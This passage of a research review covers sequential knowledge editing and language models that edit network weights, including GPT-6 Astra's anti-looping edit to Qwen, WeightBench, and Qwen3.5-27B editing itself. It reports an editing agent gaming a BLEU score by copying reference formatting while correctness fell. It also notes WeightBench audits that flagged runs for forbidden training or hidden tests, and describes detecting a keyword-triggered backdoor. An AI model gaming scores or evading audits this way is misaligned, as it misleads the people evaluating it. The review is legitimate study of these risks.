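Two earlier remedies, PRUNE and RECT, limit how much each edit changes the weights. With either one, Llama 3 still collapsed as early as it did with plain MEMIT, because even a small change can leave v_new longer than v_old after every edit.

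Norm anchoring instead fixes the length of v_new. Before the run, the editor computes 1,000 trial edits on the original model and records the typical length of v_new, about 5.3 for Llama 3, as the anchor. It then rescales every v_new to that length without changing its direction. If the matrix has grown so much that v_old is longer than the anchor, the next edit shrinks the matrix. Anchors between 4.6 and 6.0 gave almost the same score after 4,000 edits. Anchoring didn't make single edits less successful.

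With MEMIT, though, anchoring only delayed Llama 3's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500. The run that lasted combined anchoring with another method, AlphaEdit.

### Editing in unused directions

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced, is designed to make each edit without changing the outputs for keys that should be preserved. In the previous section's example, an edit to the key (1, 0) also moved the output for another key, (0.6, 0.8), by 60% of the intended change. To protect that second key, AlphaEdit subtracts the part of the edit's input pattern that lies along it, which leaves (0.64, −0.48). Rescaled to have its full effect on (1, 0), the pattern becomes (1, −0.75), and its effect on the protected key is 0.6 − 0.6, or zero.

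In general, the editor builds a projection matrix P that turns every preserved key into zero, and multiplies each change to the weights by P. If K₀ holds the preserved keys as columns, then

```
(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀,   because P K₀ = 0
```

This holds for any number of edits, so in theory the preserved outputs never change.

In practice, the keys from ordinary text use every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as unused, so each edit leaks a little into the preserved outputs. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) found that AlphaEdit's leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and was often worse than MEMIT's, even though MEMIT has no projection.

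BetaEdit keeps the projection but adds a penalty for changing preserved outputs. It also uses history-aware regularisation, which adds the key of every earlier edit to the set that new edits must avoid disturbing. This keeps new edits from overwriting old ones. It also protects general abilities, because successive edits no longer pile up in the same directions and the total change to the weights stays smaller. With random keys in place of the earlier edits' keys, the weights still drifted less than with no such protection, but the edits worked less well.

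BetaEdit also extends the projection to the keys of earlier edits and recalculates it about every 1,000 edits. When the researchers removed either this extension or the penalty, Llama 3 gave none of the new answers after 5,000 CounterFact edits.

### Early edits that help later ones

Some editors adjust a gradient before using it to change the weights. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that the most durable of these editors share a step the paper calls lifelong normalisation. The editor keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the gradients from all edits so far. It subtracts the mean from each new gradient and divides the result by the standard deviation. Removing this step made performance collapse.

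With normalisation, edits in the second half of a run worked better when the editor had already made the first half than when it started at the halfway point. The proposed explanation is that early edits give the editor a more accurate estimate of what gradients to expect, which keeps later changes bounded and makes them interfere less. The benefit should therefore level off as the estimate settles, rather than keep compounding, and Ma and colleagues recommend a short warm-up to get the benefit sooner.

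Their longest runs made 20,000 edits in 200 batches, which is easier than making them one at a time. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that existing editors performed markedly worse after 5,000 of 20,000 edits to Llama 3. They got better results by training a separate network to choose which layers to change for each fact. Both approaches need gradients, so a self-editor limited to forward passes couldn't use either without modification.

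### Making a sequence equal to one joint edit

If edits work when calculated jointly but fail when made one after another, the most direct remedy is to make the sequence produce the same result as the joint calculation. Liu and colleagues did this in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* and called it batch-equivalent editing.

They illustrate the difference with a single-weight matrix. Every key is 1, and the knowledge to preserve counts as much as one edit. In the worst case, every edit has the same target increase, r.

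| Method | Change made by edit number t | Total after 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | r/2 | 5,000r |
| History-aware | r/(t + 1) | about 8.8r |
| Batch-equivalent | r/(t(t + 1)) | just under r |

The first two methods measure each requested change from the current weight, so the target rises as the weight does. The batch-equivalent method measures every change from the original weight, so all 10,000 edits have the same target, and the weight settles there.

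For full matrices, the team proved corresponding upper limits on the norm, which grow linearly with the number of edits for the first method, grow logarithmically for the second and stay constant for the third. These limits assume that the requested changes don't get larger during the run. The feedback described above breaks that assumption, so the norm can grow exponentially even where the proven limit is linear.

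The editor keeps the original weights W₀ and two running sums. For each edit, r is now the difference between the desired output and W₀'s output for the key k.

```
A = λC + Σ k kᵀ        B = Σ r kᵀ        W = W₀ + B A⁻¹
```

The number λ sets how strongly to protect existing knowledge. After each edit, the editor updates A and B and recalculates W from W₀. Calculating all the edits together uses the same formula, so it gives the same W. The editor needs no more memory for 10,000 edits than for ten.

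The editor could also compute each new W from the previous one, which is faster and algebraically equivalent, but rounding errors build up. After 10,000 edits to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model gave 91.3% of the new answers when the editor restarted from W₀ each time, and 81.2% with the fastest step-by-step version. A self-editor should therefore keep its original weights even if it never needs to undo an edit.

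### How well the edited models held up

In the norm-anchor study, Llama 3's scores on general language tasks fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits with each of four earlier editors, including AlphaEdit without the anchor. AlphaEdit with the anchor kept working through all 20,877 edits in CounterFact, although the model became noticeably worse at recognising paraphrases. After the last edit, the model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.0% of the edited facts.

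The anchored editor did not collapse, but it still damaged the model considerably. The model preferred the correct answer for 89.8% of neighbouring subjects before editing and 60.4% afterwards. Guessing would score 50% on this test, which compares two answers, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing on these facts.

*BetaEdit*, published in May 2026, reports results after 10,000 edits. On Llama 3 and CounterFact, BetaEdit produced 73.2% of the new answers, while all ten competing editors scored zero. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, history-aware MEMIT also survived, with 93.2% against BetaEdit's 96.6%. The share of unrelated CounterFact prompts that Llama 3 answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 10.2%. (This test is stricter than the norm-anchor study's, because the correct answer must be the model's first choice.)

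The batch-equivalent results are better. The table shows percentages for Qwen3-8B, with MMLU standing for a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic subjects.

| Test | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| New answers | 98.8 | 91.3 |
| New answers, reworded prompts | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| Unrelated facts | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 83.0 | 81.5 |
| MMLU | 72.5 | 70.5 |
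| Judging grammar | 71.5 | 72.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 83.5 | 80.5 |

A batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit did even better at protecting unrelated facts in Llama 3. After 10,000 edits, it scored 20.8% on them, compared with 21.6% for two methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. So most of the loss seen with BetaEdit on the same model and dataset seems avoidable.

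These tests cover only some of what a model can do. Most of the general ones require only a label or a choice among a few given answers. Such tests can miss serious damage, as one did when Subramanian and colleagues zeroed super weights in OLMo-7B. The norm-anchor study also checked whether the model's writing became repetitive. But that study, *BetaEdit* and the batch-equivalent work did not test whether the edited models could write out solutions to mathematics problems, write programs or follow instructions. A self-improving system would need all of these abilities to keep editing.

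### Was the network or the method at fault?

The editing method caused most of the collapse. When the edits were computed with different algebra, the same networks stored the same facts and kept working. Suitable weights therefore existed, but the step-by-step methods did not find them. This weakens the argument that networks are too fragile for long runs of edits.

Even with good algebra, a matrix that takes 14,336 input numbers, as in Llama 3, can produce exact chosen outputs for at most 14,336 independent keys. Beyond that, the outputs can generally only be approximate, and protecting existing knowledge uses up some of this capacity well before the limit is reached. The slow decline in the table may partly reflect this.

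The remedies also work best when edits have distinct keys. The benchmarks mostly change one fact per subject, and the editors take the key from the subject's name. *BetaEdit* also tested taking it from the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". Even with history-aware regularisation, Llama 3 then gave only 54.7% of the new answers after 300 edits, and the model was ruined by the 2,000th. With keys taken from the subject, it gave 95.6% after 2,000 edits. A series of edits to a skill might overlap more like the last-token edits than the subject edits. But a self-editor might need only dozens of successful edits, and they might be smaller.

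The larger gap between these experiments and recursive self-improvement is that the edits do not build on one another. In batch-equivalent editing, A and B are sums, so the same edits in any order give the same final weights, whereas order matters in recursive self-improvement because the first edit is supposed to help the system find the second. The guarantee also requires the editor to compute every key and target on the original model, but a self-improving system would design each edit for its current weights.

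The guarantee may be stricter than necessary. Liu and colleagues also tried computing each target on the already edited model, in a setup where edits to one layer affect the next. After 10,000 ZsRE edits, Qwen3-8B gave 98.3% of the new answers with this method, compared with 91.3% with the joint calculation. Each edit still inserted a separate fact.

Models are also poor at combining the facts that editors insert. On a benchmark whose questions require several steps of reasoning from edited facts, the anchored editor's accuracy was 16.7% after 100 edits and 17.5% after 3,000. Accuracy was low from the start, so accumulated damage can't explain it. The anchor kept the model working, but the model still couldn't connect most of the new facts. Experiments with successive self-edits test more directly whether edits to a skill can build on each other.

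## GPT-6 Astra edits the weights of a smaller model

The methods for editing facts follow formulas that people worked out in advance. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues instead let a language model design the edit. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of other networks and asked it to identify, repair or write them without gradient descent. They predict that models like Astra will soon optimise weights by reasoning about them. Critics replied within days that Astra had mostly applied known techniques and tested the results.

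### A model that reasons in circles

The best-known of the eight experiments was an attempt to improve the mathematical ability of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion weights. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers and often gets stuck repeating the same few lines, as its developers warn in its documentation. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit, and it scored only 7.9%.

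Astra worked in a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded. It could not train the model, but it could run up to 50 batched forward passes on practice problems or texts of its own. *Self-WSP* (2026), which had the same small model edit itself, notes that Astra could check its edits only on practice questions and never saw the final tests. The prompt did mention looping as a possible problem, but not how to fix it, according to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*.

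After Astra confirmed from Qwen's answers that looping was a serious problem, it wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a productive piece of reasoning with a version that went in circles. It ran all eight texts through Qwen and recorded the hidden states at one layer. It then subtracted the average for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the difference to length 1. The resulting vector, u, has 1,024 numbers and gives the direction in which the hidden state moves when the model loops. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, retraces these steps from the logs that the MIT team released.

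### Reversing the push

In each layer of this model, the MLP block's output matrix turns 3,584 intermediate numbers into the 1,024 numbers that the block adds to the hidden state. Each column of the matrix belongs to one intermediate number. If that number is h and the column is w, the block adds h times w. The product uᵀw measures how far the column points along u, and therefore how hard it pushes towards looping when h is positive. Astra changed columns by the rule

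```
w′ = w − α(uᵀw)u
```

This is the rank-one formula from the first section, except that the editor can apply it to only some columns. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8) and a column w is (3, −1), so that uᵀw is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. With α = 1, the new column is (2.4, −1.8), and its component along u is 1.44 − 1.44 = 0, so it no longer pushes towards looping. With α = 6, the new column is (−0.6, −5.8), and its component along u is −0.36 − 4.64 = −5. In general, a component a becomes (1 − α)a, which is −5a at α = 6, so a column that pushed towards looping now pushes away from it five times as hard. The part of the column at right angles to u stays the same.

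Astra tried several versions in two middle layers, numbers 15 and 19, each on a fresh batch of practice problems. Barry lists the results:

| Columns edited per layer | α | A component a becomes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | a | about 9 |
| all 3,584 | 1 | 0 | 33 |
| all 3,584 | 2 | −a | 43 |
| all 3,584 | 3 | −2a | 48 |
| 64 | 6 | −5a | 55 |

With a random direction in place of u, accuracy was only 12.5%, so the gain did not come from simply disturbing the model. As in Fisher's model of mutation, a partly informed guess about direction was far more useful than a random step.

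To get the best result, Astra had to do more than cancel the push towards looping, and it could not tell from the weights how far to overshoot. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports that adding a single vector to a language model's hidden state at four different sizes made the model do four different tasks. A direction that represents looping at one strength could represent something else at another, which is a reason to test each strength separately.

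Astra kept the edit in the last row of the table. It changed only the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text, which probably avoided much of the effect on ordinary text. Each column has 1,024 weights, so the edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

### How much it helped

The edit raised MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1% and GSM8K from 13.8% to 67.1%. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, although Astra had practised only on mathematics. The IFEval gain makes sense if looping had also been spoiling the model's answers on that test.

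Qwen's score probably rose because it finished more answers, not because it got better at mathematics. The original model finished about 7% of its MATH-500 answers and scored 7.9%, so it seems to have got nearly everything it finished right. The edited model finished about 67% and scored 48.1%, or roughly 72% of what it finished. It was now finishing harder problems and getting some of them wrong.

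Results from a second model support this reading. Google's Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and Astra could raise its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit can remove an obstacle that hides an ability but can't add an ability the model lacks. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how far repeated edits could go, since each one would need a new obstacle to remove.

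The three benchmarks also provide little evidence about whether the edits damaged anything the original model did well, because it did badly on all three.

*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from the logs and reran its evaluation, so the result itself is solid. Maier is more concerned about how often the method works, because Astra had only one run at each budget. With 25 forward passes instead of 50, the edited model scored 14.1% on MATH-500. It scored 39.9% on IFEval, below the 49.0% from a run with ten passes. Extra passes should not make an editor worse, so luck must have played a large part, and one run is not enough to tell whether 48.1% is typical.

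Other runs on the same model found different edits. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026) lists three from its own mathematics task, all in the last layer, which Astra did not choose. One changed a single column of 1,023 stored values, while the other two made small changes to about one million and two million values. There may be no single faulty part of Qwen, and an editor may be able to interrupt the loops at many points, which would be easier than having to find one broken part. Hase and colleagues found something similar for facts, which they could overwrite in almost any layer.

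### Eight hours of search, or two minutes

Maier also objects that the MIT team did not compare the edit with easier ways to stop loops, such as changing how the model picks its next token or removing a direction with existing interpretability tools. Barry supplied one such comparison. Astra took about ten hours to settle on its edit, including 15 minutes to find u and then about eight hours and 28 forward passes to decide which columns to change and by how much. Barry noticed that this second step is a standard kind of mathematical problem.

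The edit to each matrix has the form uvᵀ, where v holds one number per column and is zero for columns that stay the same. For a token with intermediate numbers h, the edit adds (v·h)u to the hidden state. The editor wants v·h to be clearly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones:

```
minimise     Σ |vⱼ|
subject to   v·h ≤ −δ     for looping tokens
             |v·h| ≤ ε    for productive tokens
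```

This is a linear program, a problem with a linear goal and linear limits, which ordinary software can solve. The absolute values fit this form because each can be split into two linear conditions. Suppose there are only two intermediate numbers, (2, 1) on a looping token and (0, 1) on a productive one, with δ = 1 and ε = 0. The productive token forces the second entry of v to be zero, and the looping token then forces the first to be −0.5 or lower. The smallest solution is (−0.5, 0), so the edit changes only the column that is active in the loop alone. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to leave most entries at exactly zero, so solving the program determines both which columns to edit and by how much.

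In practice no v meets every condition, so Barry let the program break some of them for a penalty. It took a couple of solves of about a minute each, and Barry limited the edit to eight columns per layer. In one version, u came from Astra. In the other, a simple repetition detector labelled parts of Qwen's answers as looping or productive, and u was the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. These are Barry's measurements, with scores in percent.

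| Version | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 | 16,291 |
| Linear program, automatic u | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 | 16,271 |

The linear program changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, matched it on mathematics and came close on IFEval. The automatic version was only a few points behind, and no language model helped compute it. But Barry used the two layers Astra had chosen, and he already knew that an edit of this form would work. The linear program replaces the slowest part of Astra's work, but not the diagnosis.

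Wang and colleagues describe the whole edit as activation steering, the existing technique of adding a vector to a model's hidden state while it runs. In Astra's version, how strongly the vector is added depends on the current activations. They improved the edit by training a second vector to set that strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers, and they consider the use of invented texts clever. Barry's automatic direction came from real answers and did nearly as well, so the advantage of invented texts may depend on how the editor picks the columns.

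*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) found that tiny edits computed with gradients also stop the loops, in experiments that cost about $49 in total. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) argues that a competent human researcher would have followed the same steps as Astra, and that ordinary training is still the best way to update a model.

This changes the explanation for the edit, but the edit is still real, and a system that can do a competent researcher's work on its own would matter for self-improvement. Astra knew a technique from interpretability research, used it to find a direction quickly, and then searched for the rest. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* reports much the same approach in four frontier models used as editors. In most runs, they measured how worked examples in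 the prompt shifted the hidden state, then wrote that shift into the weights.

### Naming a game from its weights

Astra found the loop direction by running Qwen, so the experiment doesn't show whether Astra can learn anything from weights alone. In one of the MIT team's more direct tests of that, Astra read four small networks as plain text, without tools. Each had 17,253 weights and played a simplified version of Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man or Freeway on a ten-by-ten grid. Astra named the right game all four times.

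Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute in London. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, they report that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 out of 12 attempts. Both did no better than guessing when the researchers shuffled the weights, so the models must have been reading the weights. Smaller models can do some of this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) got Qwen to do it on a home computer, though in the Turing group's tests the same model was right in only 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

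The task is easier than it sounds because the first layer of these networks resembles a picture of the game. Each input represents one kind of object, such as the player or a moving hazard, in one square of the grid, and the kind is given in the prompt. If that object never appears in that square during training, the input's weights get no gradient and keep their small starting values. Goedecke plotted the size of the first-layer weights with three lines of Python, and the Breakout paddle showed up as a line along the bottom.

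Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games to see whether Astra could work out more than what a game looks like. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found all nine holes and named the game in every run, but it wrongly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fired at it. Astra worked out that the player moved down through moving hazards towards a target on the bottom row, but it never worked out that the ship was firing the hazards, and it called the game Frogger. Astra did better in one of three runs on a shooting game where the player never leaves the middle row. It reasoned that "up" and "down" must do something other than move the player, and guessed that they fired shots.

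Astra mostly missed how the layers between a network's input and output combine information, which an editor needs to know to change the network's behaviour. The input and output layers show only where the information is.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* came to a similar conclusion with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights, which Claude Opus 5.5 read without tools. Claude's arithmetic was often impressive. For example, Claude used statistics stored in one network's layers to work out that training had stopped after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, and found the pattern in the output weights that separates animals from vehicles.

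The test then moved the vehicle classes to different output positions, which doesn't change how the network works. Claude still found the two groups in their new places, but it kept naming the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order and misidentified all nine class pairs it interpreted. With a network trained on satellite images, it reported animal photographs and called one output "frog" based on a feature that responded most strongly to trees.

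By its own account, Claude read the first and last layers closely and only sampled the middle ones. Tracing a signal through 125,000 weights by hand may be too much for any reader in one reply. Most of these tests ran once, on one model.

Language models are harder still. When the MIT team asked Astra to pick the more sycophantic of two versions of Gemma 3 270M from their weights, it failed in all four attempts, even with Python. It succeeded only after the team let it see which words the models attended to, and then it was right three times out of three, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. Goworek and colleagues had Astra compare two models with 190 million weights, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra identified that model in all ten runs when the poisoned examples were used throughout training, and in seven out of ten when they came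 at the end. It never found the keyword or described what the model would do.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, criticizes the MIT post for conflating two kinds of experiment. The only networks Astra worked on from raw weights alone had 17,000 to 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, it wrote Python programs, and in the Qwen experiment it also ran the model.

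The largest network that Astra worked on without tools steered a simulated car that had to back up before jumping a ramp. The car had failed in all 256 trial episodes. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure, and changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Astra couldn't have found the edit by trial and error, since it had no chance to test anything. But 3.5% of this network is about 6,000 weights, which is plenty for a new rule that overrides the old behaviour, and Astra is good at writing new rules.

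### Networks written from zero

In another experiment, Astra received the rules and source code of a game and a network whose weights were all zero. It had to set the weights in a single reply, without tools. Its 20,486-weight Breakout network scored 517 points on average, against 25 for a network of the same design that the MIT team had trained with PPO for 500 million steps. In two other games, Astra's networks scored lower than the trained ones, with 53 against 55 in Asterix and 53 against 89 in Seaquest.

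The PPO networks were probably a weak comparison. Goworek and colleagues cite a well-tuned version that scored 679 at Breakout, though possibly under different rules. The three Astra runs scored 514, 550 and 307. They also asked Astra for networks to play mirrored and upside-down Breakout, versions that exist nowhere else. These networks averaged 515 on both versions, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either, so Astra was not reproducing a network from memory.

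GPT-6 Astra writes a computer program in the form of a network. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in its Breakout network were nonzero. Two units track which way the ball is moving, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked two models to translate the network into Python using only the weights and the game's specifications. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. Earlier models could already write good programs for these games but not good networks, so the new skill is translating programs into networks.

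Nobody knows a short program for recognising handwritten digits, so they are a better test of whether Astra can put knowledge into weights without one. Astra's networks identified 49.6% of the digits correctly. Guessing would get 10%, so Astra did put some vague knowledge of shapes into the weights. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit, which takes only a few lines of code, gets 82%, and ordinary training gets 96.7%.

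When models are free to choose the design, they avoid the dense layers that make trained networks hard to edit. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had three frontier models build systems to answer four-option school science questions after seeing ten examples. All three built a table with one fact per row, such as "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", and a fixed procedure for looking up the best match. Claude's best table answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.1% when Claude wrote the weights for a small Transformer, the standard design for language models. The same Transformer design trained from scratch on 3,358 examples scored 29.8%, while a fine-tuned copy of the pretrained model Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 82.1%.

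Removing one written line from these tables changed, on average, between 0.5 and 1.8 of the 3,530 test answers. In the terms of Kauffman's NK model, K is close to zero, so an editor can correct one line with little effect on the rest, which isn't possible in a trained network. A system could avoid fragility by building itself this way, but present evidence suggests it would lose much of its ability.

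Training can also damage a network whose weights were written directly. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested written networks on unpublished games and found that a single standard PPO update removed most of one network's success. This suggests that following a direct edit with training, as evolution followed the redesign of the minimal cell, works only if the edit leaves weights that training can improve. Astra's change to Qwen differs because it adjusts a trained network and leaves nearly all of it unchanged.

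### WeightBench

The MIT experiments were a handful of demonstrations, most of them run once. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) set 42 tasks under tighter rules, on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The editing model worked in a sealed environment that limited and recorded its runs of the network, and an automatic audit checked for forbidden training or hidden test runs.

A score starts from the gain, the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and falls with damage to other abilities, the size of the edit and the use of the testing budget:

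```
score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit size) × (1 − 0.1 × budget used)
```

All four quantities run from 0 to 1. An edit that achieves half of the possible gain but reduces performance on other tests by 10% scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If it also uses the whole allowance for size and testing, it scores 0.32.

| Task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
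| Reading weights | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing networks | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing from zero | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing without data | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the 13 repair tasks, so its repair score isn't directly comparable with the others. All the scores are lower bounds, because runs that the audit flagged counted as zero until someone reviewed them. Claude Opus had 11 flagged runs out of 77.

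Astra was not among the models tested. The strongest of those models were good at reading small networks and writing new ones. Writing improved sharply from the smallest Claude model to the largest, but repair improved much less. The four tasks that GPT-6.1 Sol skipped were about reasoning loops like Qwen's. Only Claude Opus, on three of them, and Claude Sonnet, on one, scored above zero. For about half of the 42 tasks, the known solution relied on help that the editing model did not get, such as gradients, so some failures may be due more to missing information than to a lack of skill.

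The third row matters for self-improvement because an editor that can't tell a blocked ability from a missing one will waste its budget. Marasini and colleagues mixed requests for knowledge that a network had never learned with requests that were difficult but possible, and the Claude models did about as well as guessing at telling them apart. Astra used up to 50 forward passes on its failure with Gemma 3 270M, and a system looking for its tenth or twentieth improvement would presumably have more such failures than it did at the start.

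### Finding the right place

The comparisons with Barry's linear program suggest that a language model contributes mainly by choosing where and how to intervene. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scalpel and Brush* by comparing an agent's edits with random edits and standard methods. They object that the MIT experiment had no random edit of the same size as a control. According to its logs, Astra did try a random direction, but only on practice problems.

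The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much cheaper model than Astra. It had to improve a 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model's answers to differential equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. For second-order equations, three separate runs raised the score from 0.461 to between 0.551 and 0.590. Random edits of the same shape left it between 0.457 and 0.468, so the improvement again depended on the direction of the edits.

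In a separate check of the mathematics, however, the share of correct solutions to these equations fell slightly, from 88% to between 80% and 84%. The agent had noticed that the reference answers formatted formulas in a particular way, for instance with braces around subscripts, and had taught the model to copy this formatting, which the score rewarded. Similarly, part of the gain from random noise in Gan and Isola's experiments came from better formatting. A model that edits itself to raise a flawed score could make many such gains without getting any better at the task.

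Of the three runs, one edited two middle layers, one edited the last layer, and one edited only two rows of the table that represents tokens. The middle-layer edit used gradients, which the rules allowed on practice data, so the study is not a pure test of weight-space programming.

The agent made a more useful improvement on a second task, sorting online comments by emotion. The smaller model was scored from 0 to 1 on how accurately it assigned each of seven emotions, averaged across the seven. The agent's edits raised its score on new comments from 0.100 to between 0.396 and 0.451. Koltcov and colleagues then fitted an ordinary statistical classifier and wrote it into the same rows of weights that the agent had chosen, which gave a score of 0.424. As with Barry's program, a standard method did as well as the language model once the weights to edit had been chosen.

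The researchers did not test whether a standard method could also have found the place. They did make a comparison on a related task, removing as many neurons as possible from the emotion model without harming its choices. An automatic search with the same limit on tests removed 15.9% of the neurons, compared with 14% to 21.4% in the agent runs that passed the final check. On that task at least, a language model's judgement was at most slightly better than a systematic search.

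## A 27-billion-parameter model edits itself and repairs a damaged copy

Astra was much more capable than the models it edited. Fan and colleagues removed that advantage by having models edit themselves, a next step that Takehi and colleagues had suggested. Their main subject was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, and they repeated the experiment with the 2-, 4- and 9-billion-weight versions. Each model had to get better at competition mathematics by changing its own weights and, in a separate session, repair a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged.

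### The rules of a session

A session on the model's own weights starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems and the software returns the graded answers. In each later turn, the model either runs Python code or requests a forward pass. It gets 20 passes, 200 code runs and between 2.5 and 3.5 hours. A pass can either produce up to 512 answers or return the hidden states for 256 texts. The Python session blocks gradients and optimisers. The model can change most of its weights, but not the tables that turn tokens into hidden states and back, and it can't simply multiply a whole matrix by a constant.

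The instructions also rule out edits that make the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem. Such an edit might raise the score, because the model gets no credit for a problem if it is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit.

The model gets a lot of help with method. The instructions recommend looking at failed answers first, testing a suspected cause at several strengths, keeping an edit only if it helps on problems that weren't used to choose it, and submitting nothing if no edit meets that standard. One ready-made function computes the direction between the average hidden states of two groups of answers, and another applies the rank-one formula. Together, they make an edit much like Astra's, so the model doesn't have to invent the technique.

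To find out whether an edit works, the model runs a paired test. The edited and unedited versions answer the same m problems n times each, with the same random seeds. If g is 1 for a correct answer from the unedited version and 0 for a wrong one, and g′ is the same for the edited version, then

```
dᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (g′ᵢⱼ − gᵢⱼ)      δ = (1/m) Σᵢ dᵢ      SE = s/√m
```

Here dᵢ is the gain on problem i, δ is the average gain, and s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. Suppose each version answers three problems twice. The unedited version gets 1, 0 and 2 answers right, and the edited version gets 2, 1 and 1. The gains are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which average 17 percentage points. But the standard error is 33 points, so three problems are far too few to tell whether the edit helped.

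Comparing the versions problem by problem removes the variation caused by some problems being harder than others. Some randomness remains, because the same weights with the same seeds can produce different answers from one run to the next. For the final evaluation, Fan and colleagues therefore used 490 held-out problems with eight answers each, and chose the statistical test in advance.

### A small edit in layer 8

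In its first session, the 27B model noticed that some of its answers reached a result and then repeated the same few sentences until they hit the 16,384-token limit. It compared the hidden states of one looping answer and one finished answer, and removed half of the direction between them from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

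Long answers made each test slow, and the model had used only seven of its 20 passes when time ran out. Fan and colleagues then ran a session that limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of the diagnostic problems, but 96% of the answers it finished were correct. It first edited layers 56 and 48, where the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers differed greatly, and mostly made itself worse. It then moved to layer 8, near the start of the network. It averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones, took the direction from the first average to the second, and removed 5% of that direction from the layer's two output matrices.

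The model did better with this edit in three paired tests. Across their 39 practice problems, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On the 490 held-out problems, where the model had the longer token limit, accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Some of the practice gain was probably luck, since the model had used the same pool of problems to find the edit. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* also found that gains on development problems do not always carry over to held-out ones. The held-out gain is barely distinguishable from chance. If the edit did nothing, a gain at least this large would occur about 4% of the time, and a gain or loss at least this large would occur about 8% of the time.

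### Eight more sessions

A second protocol gave the model more information from each pass. The model could test up to four edits side by side and was instructed to test the parts of an edit separately. After the model chose an edit, the software checked that edit on 256 reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it.

Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions under this protocol, which differed only in their random seeds. The model withdrew in five sessions, three times after rejecting everything it tried and twice after giving up an edit following the check. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, for the five sessions that reached the check, including these two.

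| Session | Edit | Check | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Five times the projection on one direction subtracted in the last layer | +6.6 | +4.0 |
| 5 | Logarithm of the decay rate raised by 0.5 in one layer | +0.2 | withdrawn |
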